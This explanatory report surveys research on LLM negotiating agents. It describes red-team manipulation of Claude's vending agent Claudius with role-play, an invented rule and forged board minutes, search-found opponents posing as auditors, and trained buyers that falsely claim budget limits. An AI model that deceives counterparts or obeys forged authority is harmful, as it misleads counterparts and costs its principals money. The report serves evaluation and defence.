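When one model was trained to play both roles against itself, prices moved in the seller's favour rather than settling at an even split, and more negotiations failed. In the condition where only the buyer knew both limits, the two sides together captured 90% of the possible surplus before training and 83% after training with one of the algorithms.

Honesty scores dropped consistently, but the judge, GPT-5.2, may have been partly marking down greed rather than cleverer lies. In one printed game between two copies of a trained model, the seller says that it wants a fair price that benefits both parties and asks $7.00 for a bag of salt. The buyer paid $6.50, above its limit of $6.17. GPT-5.2 gave this seller 0 for honesty, though the untrained model had used almost the same bland words and the only real difference was the price.

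The result is still worrying for firms that train agents on profit, because the scores fell even though the training did not explicitly reward deception. It comes from a single small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, so larger models might respond differently.

### Whether other agents catch the lie

A lie that fools one agent might not fool several. The best test is still *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023), in which six GPT-4 agents negotiated over projects such as a coastal sports complex. The parties included the company behind it, the ministry paying for it, an environmental group and a trade union. The five issues they had to settle allowed 720 possible packages. A deal needed the support of five of the six parties, including the company and the ministry, and only 55 packages met that condition.

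In one version, the researchers secretly told one agent that it would do best if the talks failed and that it should try to isolate another party. The share of games that ended in agreement fell from 81% to 63%, and to 58% when the researchers also chose which party it should isolate.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers ran each version 20 times, so falls of this size could be due to chance. The test also became stricter, because a deal now had to satisfy all five of the other parties, whereas normally it could leave one of the smaller ones unhappy. When the researchers instead made one ordinary party greedy rather than a saboteur, agreement fell to 57%, so the damage from hidden sabotage is hard to tell apart from that of selfishness.

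Some agents wrote in their private notes that the saboteur's proposals were out of line with everyone else's, and they kept to the majority's terms. Another noticed this too but still adopted some of the saboteur's terms. The saboteur did best when its demands also suited the company and the ministry, because they then joined it against the victim. Honest agents can expose a liar by giving the others something to compare its proposals with, but they have less reason to do so when the lie benefits them.

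Agents can also pass false messages to one another. Huang and colleagues describe Microsoft's tests of larger networks, in which a single malicious message spread through more than 100 agents and circulated for over twelve minutes.

The best-known case outside the laboratory involved a second agent whose job was to supervise the first. In late 2025 Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs put a Claude model called Claudius in charge of a vending machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. Claudius ordered stock, set prices and haggled with reporters over the office chat system, as Joanna Stern described in an article republished by To Vima. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, it started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase on its own.

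The first version, which ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was strict while only a few people could talk to it. Then Stern let in nearly 70 journalists. One spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it then announced a day of free goods. Another made up a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, accused Claudius of breaking it, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius cut every price to zero. It also agreed to buy a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes" and gave it away. By then Claudius was more than $1,000 in the red, though the journalists later returned the console.

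For the second version, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added another agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. For a while Claudius refused discounts and special orders. Then a reporter produced a forged company document and forged board minutes purporting to suspend the chief executive's authority and all sales for profit. Claudius told Seymour Cash, who accepted the news after the two discussed it, and everything was free again.

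The supervisor didn't help because it had no better information than the agent it supervised. It got its account of the board's decision from Claudius, which had got it from the reporter. A human manager would have called someone on the board. A second agent adds protection only if it can check a claim through a channel that the liar doesn't control, such as a company register or a message from a known account.

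This was the same Sonnet 4.5 that showed almost no weakness in the simulated market. A dishonest business there had only one fixed description to work with, while the reporters had days to see which stories were failing and try new ones. They were also colleagues in the same office, so they could plausibly have known the company's rules. Anthropic and Andon Labs thought that Claudius might have lost track of its goals as the record of its conversations grew. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, added that the newsroom version had fewer safeguards than the ones Anthropic's customers use.

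The reporters were trying to make the system fail, with Anthropic's approval, and risked nothing by lying, so we can't use the case to estimate how often a normal deployment would fail. But it does show that a good score against fixed attacks is a poor guide to how an agent will handle people who keep trying to manipulate it.

### What newer models change

The newest models in these tests are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and developers have since released stronger ones. The cruder attacks will probably become less effective. Fake awards and simple injections worked on GPT-4o but hardly at all on Sonnet 4.5, and developers can train against an attack once researchers publish it. Agents should also sell below their own limits less often as models get better at keeping track of numbers, and a separate price check can already prevent such sales.

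Trust in ordinary claims may be slower to change. In the grocery games, GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher for credulity than GPT-5.2 (2.31 versus 2.25 as a buyer, and 2.51 versus 2.35 as a seller). The differences are too small to show that newer models are getting worse, but there is no sign of improvement.

A stronger model with web access can find out that there is no treaty on coffee prices, but it can't tell from a buyer's words whether a dealer has privately offered that buyer a machine for 65. More intelligence helps little with the second claim, because the model lacks the evidence to check it. The counterpart's agent will also improve, and will write more believable stories and better forgeries than the ones that fooled Claudius.

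The most useful test for current models would be to run the same negotiation with and without a plausible false claim and compare the final prices. The early result in which a model gained 20% by pretending to be desperate came from a comparison like this, but the deceived model was GPT-4, an older model. The coffee-bean study counts only sales below the seller's limit, a measure that would miss most of the money a better model could lose to such a claim.

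## Can agents withstand an opponent that learns, and can training help?

A buyer who tells only one lie may pick one that doesn't work, but with repeated practice on the same agent, the buyer can drop what fails and refine what works, and should get close to the worst deal the agent will accept.

### Measuring exploitability

Let u(A, B) be agent A's average gain against opponent B, and let B* be the opponent that earns the most for itself against A. The exploitability of A is then:

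benchmark − u(A, B*)

The benchmark is the gain A should be able to get, often its payoff in equilibrium.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split of $100, and the other either accepts it or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Suppose an agent accepts any positive offer. Many opponents will offer it $40 or $50, so it looks like a decent bargainer, but the strongest opponent against it offers $1. If the benchmark is an even split, the agent's exploitability is $49, the difference between the $50 benchmark and the $1 it receives.

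An exploitability figure means little without the benchmark and the rules of the game. Measured against equilibrium play, an agent that accepts an offer of one dollar has zero exploitability if the game allows only one offer, because a dollar is better than nothing and the second player takes it in the standard equilibrium. Accepting that dollar is a real weakness once the agent can make a counter-offer. In Rubinstein's model with discount factors of 0.9, the responder should get about $47 of $100, so an agent that takes the first dollar gives up about $46.

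An agent that refuses anything below $40 does better, because an opponent that learns this will offer $40. But the agent gets nothing from an opponent that offers less and never learns to raise its offer.

Nobody can calculate B* for a language-model agent, because the opponent could send any text. Researchers instead search for a strong opponent and measure the loss it causes. A better search might find an opponent that causes a bigger loss, so the measured loss is only a lower bound on the worst case.

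*Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, presented at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR, tests agents in auctions, markets and public goods games, in which players decide how much to contribute to something they will share. Each game has an equilibrium that can be calculated exactly, and the paper compares the agents' results with it. It also tests the agents against rational and adversarial opponents. The agents conceded too much and gave way to anchoring and pressure, even in simple games.

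In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues had models divide a set of items that each side valued differently. Even a simple, rigid strategy called "Tough" exposed weaknesses in Gemini and Claude models.

### An opponent selected for profit

*Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest measurements of what a learning opponent can do. The opponent ran on GPT-5.2, and only its instructions changed. In each of five rounds, a search program wrote three variants of each set of instructions, played several games with each variant against the same target agent, and kept the four variants that earned the most. It tried only about 60 variants in total. The search used only the profits as feedback, with no list of known attacks and no judge to read the conversations.

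Their ultimatum game lasts up to ten turns, and both sides can make proposals. The players divide 100, and each has a cost of 30, so a deal creates a surplus of 40. An even split gives each side 20, and both get nothing if they don't reach a deal. After the search, the researchers played 20 games against each target.

| Target agent | Opponent's average gain before the search | Opponent's average gain after the search | Target's average gain after the search |
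| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 | 65.00 | −25.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 | 64.45 | −24.45 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 | 57.85 | −17.85 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 | 55.25 | −15.25 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | −2.40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | −13.10 |

Before the search, all six targets seemed competent, because the opponent got only slightly more than half of the surplus. After the search, all six would have done better by refusing every offer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted 5 out of 100 in game after game, although taking part cost it 30. Measured against an even split, its exploitability is at least 45.

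The two gains add up to 40 for every target except GPT-5.2, where they add up to 26. This implies that GPT-5.2 walked away from about 7 of its 20 games and lost about 20 in each of the other 13, giving away more than the whole surplus.

The results were similar in the other games. In one, the target rented out a computer chip that cost it 40 to provide and was worth 80 to the opponent. Five of the six targets rented it out below cost on average. In another, two players had to raise 100 for a project worth 70 to each, and GPT-OSS-120B paid the full 100. In an auction where both bidders valued the item at 30, the opponent's average profit against GPT-OSS-120B was 29.15, so the opponent usually won with a bid of less than 1.

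The search found several ordinary bargaining tactics without any prompting. The opponent asked for the lowest acceptable price, opened with extreme demands, and offered a few options that all favoured itself. It invented a budget cap and later exceeded it. In the auction, it proposed that both sides bid low, but then outbid the target. In other messages, it posed as an auditor or the test's organisers, or claimed that the numbers in an offer meant the opposite of what they appeared to mean.

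Wang and colleagues emphasise that the opponent relied mainly on negotiation-style pressure and seldom on prompt injection, but their own examples fit this poorly. Of the six groups into which they sort the ultimatum game messages, four imitate official instructions or technical notices. This matters for defence because a developer can train a model to ignore fake notices but can hardly stop counterparts from opening with low offers. The losses may also be somewhat exaggerated, since a fake notice from the organisers of a test is easier to believe during a test than during a real purchase.

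Developers have released much stronger models since then, but counterparts can use those too. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models. More capable agents created more surplus together and took more of it from weaker agents. A firm that upgrades its agent may therefore only keep pace with counterparts that upgrade too. More hopefully, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* finds that more capable models are better at avoiding contracts that leave them worse off than no deal.

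### Knowing what the other side wants

Agents are good at inferring what people want, but Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* that they make poor use of this information, so they may be less dangerous opponents than that skill suggests. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery time, colour and warranty. In some conditions, the buyer, the seller or both received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. Each condition had 100 negotiations, and the deals were scored for each side from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (ideal for that side).

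| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Negotiations without a deal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the seller did worse on average and the buyer did better, but these averages exclude failed negotiations. If failures count as zero, the list lowered the seller's score from about 0.39 to 0.31 and left the buyer's at about 0.56.

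The sellers had understood the list, since by the middle of the talks the informed agents' written reasoning identified the other side's main priorities with an accuracy above 0.7. But the sellers used this knowledge to please the buyer, whereas a competent human salesperson would have charged more for concessions. The final price differed by less than $1,000 between deals in which the seller gave up its preferred car model or interior and deals in which the buyer did.

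Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents, before each offer, to name something they would concede and something they wanted in return. When both sides knew each other's priorities, the requirement raised the share of failed negotiations from 13% to 20% and did not make the deals more efficient. The individual offers looked more sensible, but the agents didn't connect them into a plan.

This agrees with the grocery games of Miceli-Barone and colleagues, where knowing both limits gave agents no advantage. The opponent in *Profit is the Red Team* also ran on an ordinary model, and in the ultimatum game it did only slightly better than an even split until the search gave it a strategy.

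### The pull of the first number

In 123 of the car negotiations, all over a sedan, the first price proposed strongly predicted the final price. How much each side cared about price hardly mattered. This suggests anchoring but doesn't prove it, because the researchers didn't set the opening prices.

*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of the opening price. A seller asked either $550 or $520 for a camera, and the lower opening reduced the final price by about $12 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, $15 for Gemini 1.0 Pro and $5 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. When the buyer named the first price, the two Pro models paid even less, but Flash paid more than in either of the other cases. The comparison covers only three models, all of them old. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) also found strong anchoring in newer frontier models, and argues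 that better general reasoning won't remove it.

A high opening price can also carry real information, because sellers with high costs tend to ask for more, so ignoring it completely would be a mistake too. A better defence is to set an opening offer and a target from outside evidence, such as recent sale prices, before reading the other side's figure. A conventional program can do this and pass the numbers to the model.

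### Training a tougher buyer

Reinforcement learning can change an agent's bargaining much more than a prompt can. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer based on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on 802 products from Amazon and tested it on 128 others. If the buyer's limit is b, the seller's is s and they agree on a price p, the buyer's reward is:

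(b − p) / |b − s|

In the machine sale, a price of 70 gives the buyer a reward of (100 − 70)/40 = 0.75, and walking away gives 0. If the seller's limit is above the buyer's, any purchase gives a negative reward. An offer above the buyer's limit ends the game with a reward of −1. The buyer therefore learns when to walk away as well as how to haggle.

At first the buyer learned to open with very low offers, and many sellers walked away. It then raised its opening offers until sellers would deal with it again. Later in training it lowered its offers again, but by then it had learned to keep sellers talking, and it closed about 90% of the possible deals. On a product with a limit of $56, the untrained model opened at $50 and soon paid the full $56. The trained buyer opened at $10 and got the product for $30 after falsely claiming that it could go no higher, which is consistent with the loss of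 honesty in the grocery games.

The researchers also tested the buyer against sellers with hostile instructions. One begged for a higher price, one used insults and threats, and one refused nearly everything. The table gives the average reward.

| Seller | Trained buyer | GPT-5.4 with high reasoning | Same buyer before training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Begging | 0.70 | 0.38 | −0.02 |
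| Insulting | 0.50 | 0.13 | −0.16 |
| Unyielding | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.37 |

Training clearly helped the buyer against pleas and insults. The paper says that the trained buyer more than doubled the surplus of its best rivals against the begging seller, but its figures are 70% of the surplus per deal for the trained buyer and 42% for those rivals, which is less than double. The trained buyer still got only about an eighth of the surplus against the unyielding seller, whose only tactic was refusing to concede.

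The trained buyer also did better than a GPT-5.4 buyer against a seller running on GPT-5.4, a model it had not faced in training. The paper reports an average reward of 0.41 for the trained buyer and 0.18 for GPT-5.4. The 0.41 is probably too high, because the paper also reports it as the share of surplus per completed deal, and a quarter of the negotiations failed. Counting the failures as zero gives about 0.31, which is still well above 0.18.

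None of these sellers learned, and the hostile ones followed fixed instructions. The researchers didn't search for a seller that could beat the trained buyer. Such a seller might discover that the buyer says "I can go no higher" at $30 when it can pay $56, and wait for a better offer. Liu and colleagues show that training makes an agent a better bargainer and steadier under pressure, but they didn't measure how exploitable the trained agent is.

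The skill may not carry over to other kinds of bargaining either. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, trained a much smaller, 4-billion-parameter model on six tasks that included price haggling, job offers and meeting times. As a buyer, it opened below its target price 3% of the time before training and 78% afterwards. Combining the training from all six tasks gave it an average score of 0.627, about the same as GPT-5.2's 0.613. But how much training on one task helped with the others depended on how similar their structures were. Training on a broad task with many issues helped on nearly all the others, while training on the most unusual tasks helped on none. A firm that trains its agent to haggle over prices would need to test it separately on contracts.

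### Telling the agent to try harder

Most firms won't train a model, so they need to know how much they can gain from better instructions. Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026) tested this with GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. In one task the agent bought a product, and in the other it arranged a meeting with someone whose preferred times were the reverse of its user's. The main score is the share of the available value that the agent wins. A buyer who pays 98 in the machine sale would score (100 − 98)/40 = 0.05.

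Nearly all the purchases went through, and all four models scored close to zero. Some runs added explicit advice to check every source and push for the user's best outcome. GPT-5.4 gained the most, 0.12 on purchases and 0.21 on meetings, while GPT-4.1 hardly improved.

The benchmark also compares each decision with what a simple, sensible policy would have done. GPT-4.1 was careless in 95% of its purchases. The other three models bargained diligently in about 90% of theirs and still got bad prices, so more effort wouldn't have helped them much.

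GPT-5.4 did surprisingly badly here, given that it won 40% of the surplus in the study by Liu and colleagues. Microsoft's seller always made the first offer and set it above the buyer's limit, whereas the buyer made the first offer in the negotiation that Liu and colleagues describe in detail. Anchoring may explain some of the gap, but the sellers also ran on different models. A single score on either test is a poor guide to how the agent will do against a new counterpart.

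Microsoft Research also tested the agent against counterparts that tried to manipulate it. In the meeting task, every model except Sonnet 4.6 did substantially worse, and those models seldom refused to deal with the manipulator. In the purchasing task, scores stayed about the same because they were already almost as low as they could go.

Wang and colleagues tested more specific instructions. They showed each target the games in which it had lost the most, had it write a short list of rules based on them, and put the rules at the start of its prompt. In the ultimatum game, all six targets went from a loss to a gain. GPT-OSS-120B went from −25 to 7, and GPT-5.2 went from −13.10 to 9.30, the best result.

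A single line of code rejecting any share below 30 would have prevented all the losses. The rules' contribution is therefore mainly the gains above zero, which ranged from 1.55 to 9.30 out of a surplus of 40. Even the best target gained less than half of the 20 it would have received from an even split.

This test used the same opponent whose tricks the rules described. Wang and colleagues report that when they repeated the search, most of their improved agents held up, while a minority needed further rounds of attack and correction. They call this evidence preliminary and give no figures for it.

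### Limits outside the model

Instructions and training both leave the final decision to a model that reads the counterpart's messages. A safer design gives some decisions to an ordinary program that doesn't read the messages and so can't be swayed by them. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) reports that agents in consumer markets sometimes overspend or make unreasonable deals, and such a program can prevent the most obvious of these failures. After the model proposes a deal, the program calculates its value to the principal and blocks the deal if that value is below the limit.

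The program has to value the whole contract, though. If the seller's minimum is 60 and the agent agrees to 61 with free delivery that costs the seller 5, a check on the price alone would approve the deal even though the seller nets only 56.

Even a perfect price floor leaves most of the surplus unprotected. A seller with a floor of 60 can't sell at 59 but can still sell at 61 to a buyer who might have paid 100. When Liu and colleagues trained a buyer, their software enforced such a floor by intercepting any offer below the sellers' cost. The trained buyer still took 84% of the surplus in its completed deals.

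A firm could set the floor higher than its real limit. Suppose buyers' limits are equally likely to fall anywhere between 60 and 100, and every buyer is skilled enough to push the agent down to its floor. A floor of 60 then earns the seller nothing. A floor of f earns f − 60 from each buyer who can afford it, so the average gain is:

(f − 60) × (100 − f) / 40

The seller's average earnings are highest, at 10, with a floor of 80, which half the buyers can pay. The seller loses sales to everyone whose limit is between 60 and 80. This floor is in effect a fixed price of 80 for the machine, and an agent is worth using only if it earns more than that fixed price would.

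Code can also keep the limit secret. In the freight broker of Nguyen and colleagues, a separate program holds the limit and gives the conversational model only its next offer, so the model can't reveal the limit. The counterpart can still learn about the limit from the pattern of offers. The design is also awkward for contracts with many terms, because the model has to know something about its principal's priorities to suggest good trades.

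Checking claims against independent records helps catch false ones. *BazaarBench* (2026), a test of online marketplaces run by agents, compares what agents say with records of who owns the goods, their condition and existing commitments. A real marketplace could make the same comparison before a sale and catch a seller that offers a machine it doesn't own or has already promised to someone else. For claims without a record, such as a rival's private offer, a firm can forbid its agent to lower the price until evidence arrives through another channel.

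A person can review the remaining cases. The rule for referring them should also be in code, because a deceived model has no reason to refer the case itself. For example, the program could refer any sale within 5 of the limit, which would catch the one at 61. A buyer who learned the rule would offer 66 to avoid review. Random checks on other deals would make this riskier for the buyer but would take more staff time. The reviewer should also see the original messages, since a summary by the deceived agent would probably repeat the deception.

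### What would show that an agent is robust

The most convincing test would run a new search for attacks after the agent's defences are in place. The opponent should know about the defences and have a large budget of attempts. Testers should report how the agent's losses grow as that budget increases. Losses that level off well before the budget runs out are good evidence that the agent is robust, but if they are still growing at the end, the test shows only how the agent performs against a search of that size. Using opponents built on several different models would help, because a single model may repeatedly miss the same tactic.

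Testers should report the agent's share of the surplus, counting failed deals as zero. If they counted only sales below the limit, an agent that always sold at 61 would get a perfect score. They should also report how the agent does against ordinary counterparts, because an agent that refuses every offer never loses money but is useless. A fixed price is a good baseline because it is easy to set up and no opponent can negotiate it down.

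Testers also need to run many games. An agent that suffers no bad loss in 20 games could still have a 14% chance of one in each game, because an agent with that risk would get through 20 games without a bad loss about 5% of the time. To rule out a rate of one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, testers would need about 3,000 games without a bad loss, all against the strongest opponent they had found.

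## What machines can perceive of faces, voices and social cues

Suppose the seller in the machine sale asks for 90. The buyer frowns, says nothing for four seconds, and then claims to have a budget of at most 70. To use this reaction, the seller has to detect the signals (the frown and the silence), infer a state such as annoyance, and then infer an intention, in this case whether the buyer is bluffing.

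A machine can measure a social cue accurately and still misinterpret it. Software can time a buyer's pause to the millisecond, but the buyer may have paused because they were annoyed, checking a spreadsheet or waiting for a colleague to nod. Even if the software correctly detects annoyance, the buyer may be telling the truth about the budget.

Most automated negotiators receive only text, so they can't see a frown. Walmart's chatbot and the agents in the MIT competition, for example, exchanged written messages. Such agents also can't detect a long silence unless the developer gives the model the time each message arrived. If a system transcribes a phone call before the model processes it, the model doesn't receive the speaker's tone of voice either.

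### Recognising emotion

Models that take in video, sound and text still recognise emotion somewhat worse than people do. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) describes EmoBench-M, a test that uses more than 5,000 clips from 11 collections. People scored about 73 out of 100, and the best of 19 models scored about 62. A model usually answers once per clip, so the test doesn't show whether it could adjust its judgement of someone's emotion as a conversation goes on.

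On tests like this, the answer scored as correct is usually the label human annotators chose, which may differ from what the person in the clip felt. A model with a perfect score would reproduce the annotators' judgements, including their mistakes.

General-purpose models are the worst at recognising emotions. *Multimodal Large Language Models Meet Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Reasoning* (2025), a survey, compares models on DFEW, a collection of film clips. Video-LLaVA, a general video model not trained specifically on emotion, averaged 26% across seven emotions, where guessing would give about 14%, and scored zero on two of them. Video models trained on such clips did much better, especially on disgust, fear and surprise. These results may not carry over to negotiation, because film actors want the audience to recognise what their characters feel, while a buyer may be trying to hide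 their emotions.

An agent that reads only text may miss less emotion than expected. In *Pioneering Multimodal Emotion Recognition in the Era of Large Models* (2025), models that could describe emotions in any words scored 55.6% from video alone, 54.8% from text alone and 47.2% from sound alone. The researchers tested only one small audio model, so the low score for sound may reflect that model more than what voices reveal. In *Emotion-LLaMAv2 and MMEVerse* (2026), commercial models stayed competitive on another emotion test with images and text but no sound.

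Better models may not close the remaining gap, because faces are an unreliable guide to feelings. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a research review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, concluded that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but that expressions vary a great deal between cultures, situations, and people in the same situation. The same expression can go with several emotions or with none. A buyer who scowls at a contract may be angry about the price or concentrating on the small print. A program could therefore detect every scowl correctly and still misread the buyer, particularly if it learned from the faces of another culture.

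### Detecting lies

People are poor at telling when someone is lying. In 2006, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of many experiments and found that people distinguished lies from truths with about 54% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. They detected lies better when they could hear the speaker than when they could only see the speaker, which counts against the popular idea that a liar's face reveals the lie.

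Language models do about as well from transcripts. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) had four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge 700 statements, about half of them lies. The statements included hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court testimony and interviews with students who denied cheating in a trivia game. The models got 54.6% of their 39,200 judgements right.

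The researchers gave the models the principles of one of seven theories of deception, and in half the runs added passages from the research behind it. The passages made no difference to accuracy, and the choice of theory changed it only slightly, from 51% to 59%. But the models called 88% of the statements true when given a theory that people are honest by default, and only 32% when given one based on checking for verifiable details. A firm that tells its agent to watch out for lies should therefore expect more accusations, but not necessarily more accurate ones.

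Adding video helps some systems detect some lies. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) used two video collections. One has 121 clips from real trials, in which a statement generally counts as a lie if the court found against the speaker. The other has 320 clips of people describing someone they like or dislike, lying half the time at the researchers' request. The table gives the share of correct judgements.

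| System | Trial clips | Instructed lies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neural network trained on video, sound and transcripts | 83.5% | 60.4% |
| Same type of network, video only | 82.1% | 54.1% |
| RoBERTa, a small language model, trained on transcripts | 76.3% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o, transcripts plus a few labelled examples | 79.6% | 55.7% |
| LLaVA-NEXT-Video, video only, no training on the task | 52.1% | 50.0% |
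| Qwen2VL, video only, no training on the task | 51.2% | 50.3% |

The two general video models did barely better than guessing, partly because they failed to detect the signals. LLaVA-NEXT-Video described one woman as calm, with few hand gestures, but human annotators had recorded raised eyebrows, repeated nods and complex hand movements. Its developers recommend giving it 16 frames per video, whereas the trained networks received ten frames a second.

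The same design was right 83% of the time on the court clips but only 60% of the time on the instructed lies. Miah and colleagues think that the liars in court had not rehearsed and so showed more signs of lying. That is doubtful, since witnesses often prepare their testimony, and other explanations are possible. Courts sometimes reach the wrong verdict, and with so few clips a network might learn to recognise particular speakers or recordings. GPT-4o's training data may have included accounts of some of the trials. A score from 121 clips also has a margin of error of about 7 points either way.

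Better data would help settle this, but it is scarce. *DeceptionX* (2026) addresses the shortage by using models to annotate existing videos in more detail, with human checks. This adds explanations but no new examples of people lying. Neither of the video collections that Miah and colleagues used involves bargaining. A bluff about a budget is probably closer to the instructed lies, because a negotiator can prepare it and may have used it many times.

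### When most alarms are false

Suppose a firm nevertheless had a detector that was right 70% of the time, on bluffs and honest statements alike. According to *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people can reach about 70% with structured methods, such as planned interviews or scoring a transcript for detail, but researchers often consider that too low for sensitive uses. If 20% of 1,000 statements about budgets are bluffs, the detector produces these results:

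| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bluffs | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Honest statements | 240 | 560 | 800 |
| Total | 380 | 620 | 1,000 |

Only 140 of the 380 alarms are correct, or 37%, because honest statements outnumber bluffs four to one. An agent that believed everybody would be right 80% of the time, which is more often than the detector. If a is the detector's accuracy and b is the share of bluffs, the share of alarms that are correct is:

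ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

If 20% of statements are bluffs, a detector would have to be 80% accurate for half of its alarms to be correct, and about 97% accurate for nine in ten to be correct. At the 54.6% accuracy that Markowitz and Levine measured, 23% of alarms would be correct, barely above the 20% expected from picking statements at random.

Nobody should accuse a supplier of lying on such evidence, but the alarms could still be worth money. Take the seller from the earlier example, who can ask 64 and be sure of earning 4, or ask 80 and earn 20 only if the buyer's claim about another dealer is false. When 20% of such claims are false, both choices earn 4 on average. A seller who asks 80 after an alarm and 64 otherwise would earn:

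0.14 × 20 + 0.62 × 4 = 5.28

That is about a third more, even though most of the detector's alarms are wrong. Of the 800 honest buyers, 240 lose a deal they would have accepted at 64. If the detector were 54.6% accurate, the seller would gain only 4.29 on average, and even this assumes that buyers don't learn what sets off the alarm.

### What the counterpart wants and believes

Understanding a counterpart also means working out what they want and believe, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. Much of the evidence for this is in the counterpart's words, so an agent that reads only text is at less of a disadvantage here.

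*NegotiationToM* (Chan, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 395 conversations in which two people played campsite neighbours dividing up food, water and firewood. After each round, a model had to work out how each person ranked the three items and how each thought the other ranked them. It also had to identify the intention behind each remark, such as building rapport or playing down the other side's needs.

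GPT-4 did best on wishes and beliefs, with 63% and 58% correct, but three graduate students got 91% on both. GPT-4 tracked wishes correctly through a whole conversation only 18% of the time, compared with 75% for the students. A common mistake among the models was to name an item at random when nobody had revealed a preference yet. A negotiator that does this may concede something the counterpart doesn't want.

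These models are old, and their scores depended heavily on how the researchers asked the question. GPT-4's score for wishes fell from 63% to 20% when it had to give the three items as a single ranking. In *XToM*, Chan, Yim and colleagues (2025) translated items from this test and two others into Chinese, German, French and Japanese, and tried ten newer models, including DeepSeek R1. The models had a good command of all the languages, but their performance on questions about people's mental states still varied by language. A firm that tests its agent in English can't assume it will understand a supplier negotiating in Japanese equally well.

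In both tests, a model answers questions about conversations it took no part in. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead had agents negotiate 160 job offers and supply contracts with each other. Each negotiation had five issues, and on one of them both sides wanted the same outcome. The agents reached a deal 96% of the time but missed that outcome in 77% of their deals. A random choice among the packages both sides would accept would have missed it about 75% of the time.

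Li and colleagues then gave a model the transcript and one side's private information, and asked it about the counterpart. It named the counterpart's top priority correctly 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It misjudged the counterpart's limit by an average of 23 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers had set both sides' limits at 30% of their best possible score, so assuming that the counterpart's limit matched the known side's would have worked much better. The model was nearly as confident when it was wrong about the top priority (0.52) as when it was right (0.54), so a firm would get little warning of a mistake from the model's confidence.

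Some of the model's errors came from the interests it had been assigned. The researchers showed it the same transcript twice, changing only its assigned priorities. It correctly named the counterpart's top priority 67% of the time when its own priorities matched the counterpart's, and 52% of the time when they were in the reverse order. People make this mistake too. It matters most in negotiation, where the best trades depend on noticing that the other side cares about different things.

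Tone and status had smaller effects. The model was right 53% of the time when the researchers rewrote the counterpart's messages in a firm tone, and 47% when they rewrote them in an accommodating one. Calling the counterpart senior didn't change how often the model identified the top priority, but it raised the model's estimate of the counterpart's limit by about one point. Li and colleagues don't name the models, and a single model answered all the questions, so other models may behave differently.

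The car sellers in Cosentino and colleagues' study identified the buyer's priorities much more accurately, but they had received a list of them. Hua and colleagues report that, before training, their small model could often work out what a counterpart wanted but was much worse at predicting what the counterpart would do next. For example, a seller may know that a buyer wants fast delivery without knowing whether the buyer will walk away if delivery is slow.

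### Emotion as a bargaining tactic

If an agent reacts to emotional cues, its counterpart can fake them. In *EvoEmo*, Long, Xu and colleagues (2025) searched for displays of emotion that would make a selling agent lower its price. Before each message, their program gave the buying agent a short instruction such as "You feel angry", using six emotions and a neutral state. A table of 49 probabilities determined which emotion came next. For example, an angry buyer might turn sad half the time.

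The program began with random sequences of emotions, had buyers use them against a seller, and favoured the ones that scored best. It made new sequences by joining the start of one to the end of another and changing some emotions at random, and updated the probabilities to match. It repeated this for five generations. Apart from a constant, the score for a completed deal was:

saving / (1 + log(number of rounds))

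The saving is the price cut divided by the gap between the seller's target price and its cost. If a seller with a cost of 60 starts at its target price of 120 and settles for 90, the saving is 0.5. The score is 0.19 if the deal took five rounds and 0.15 if it took ten, so the search favoured quick deals as well as cheap ones. A failed negotiation scored zero.

The agents ran on GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1, in all nine pairings of buyer and seller. They bargained in writing over 20 items priced between $50 and $5,000 from the classified-ads site Craigslist. The sellers had no instructions about emotion.

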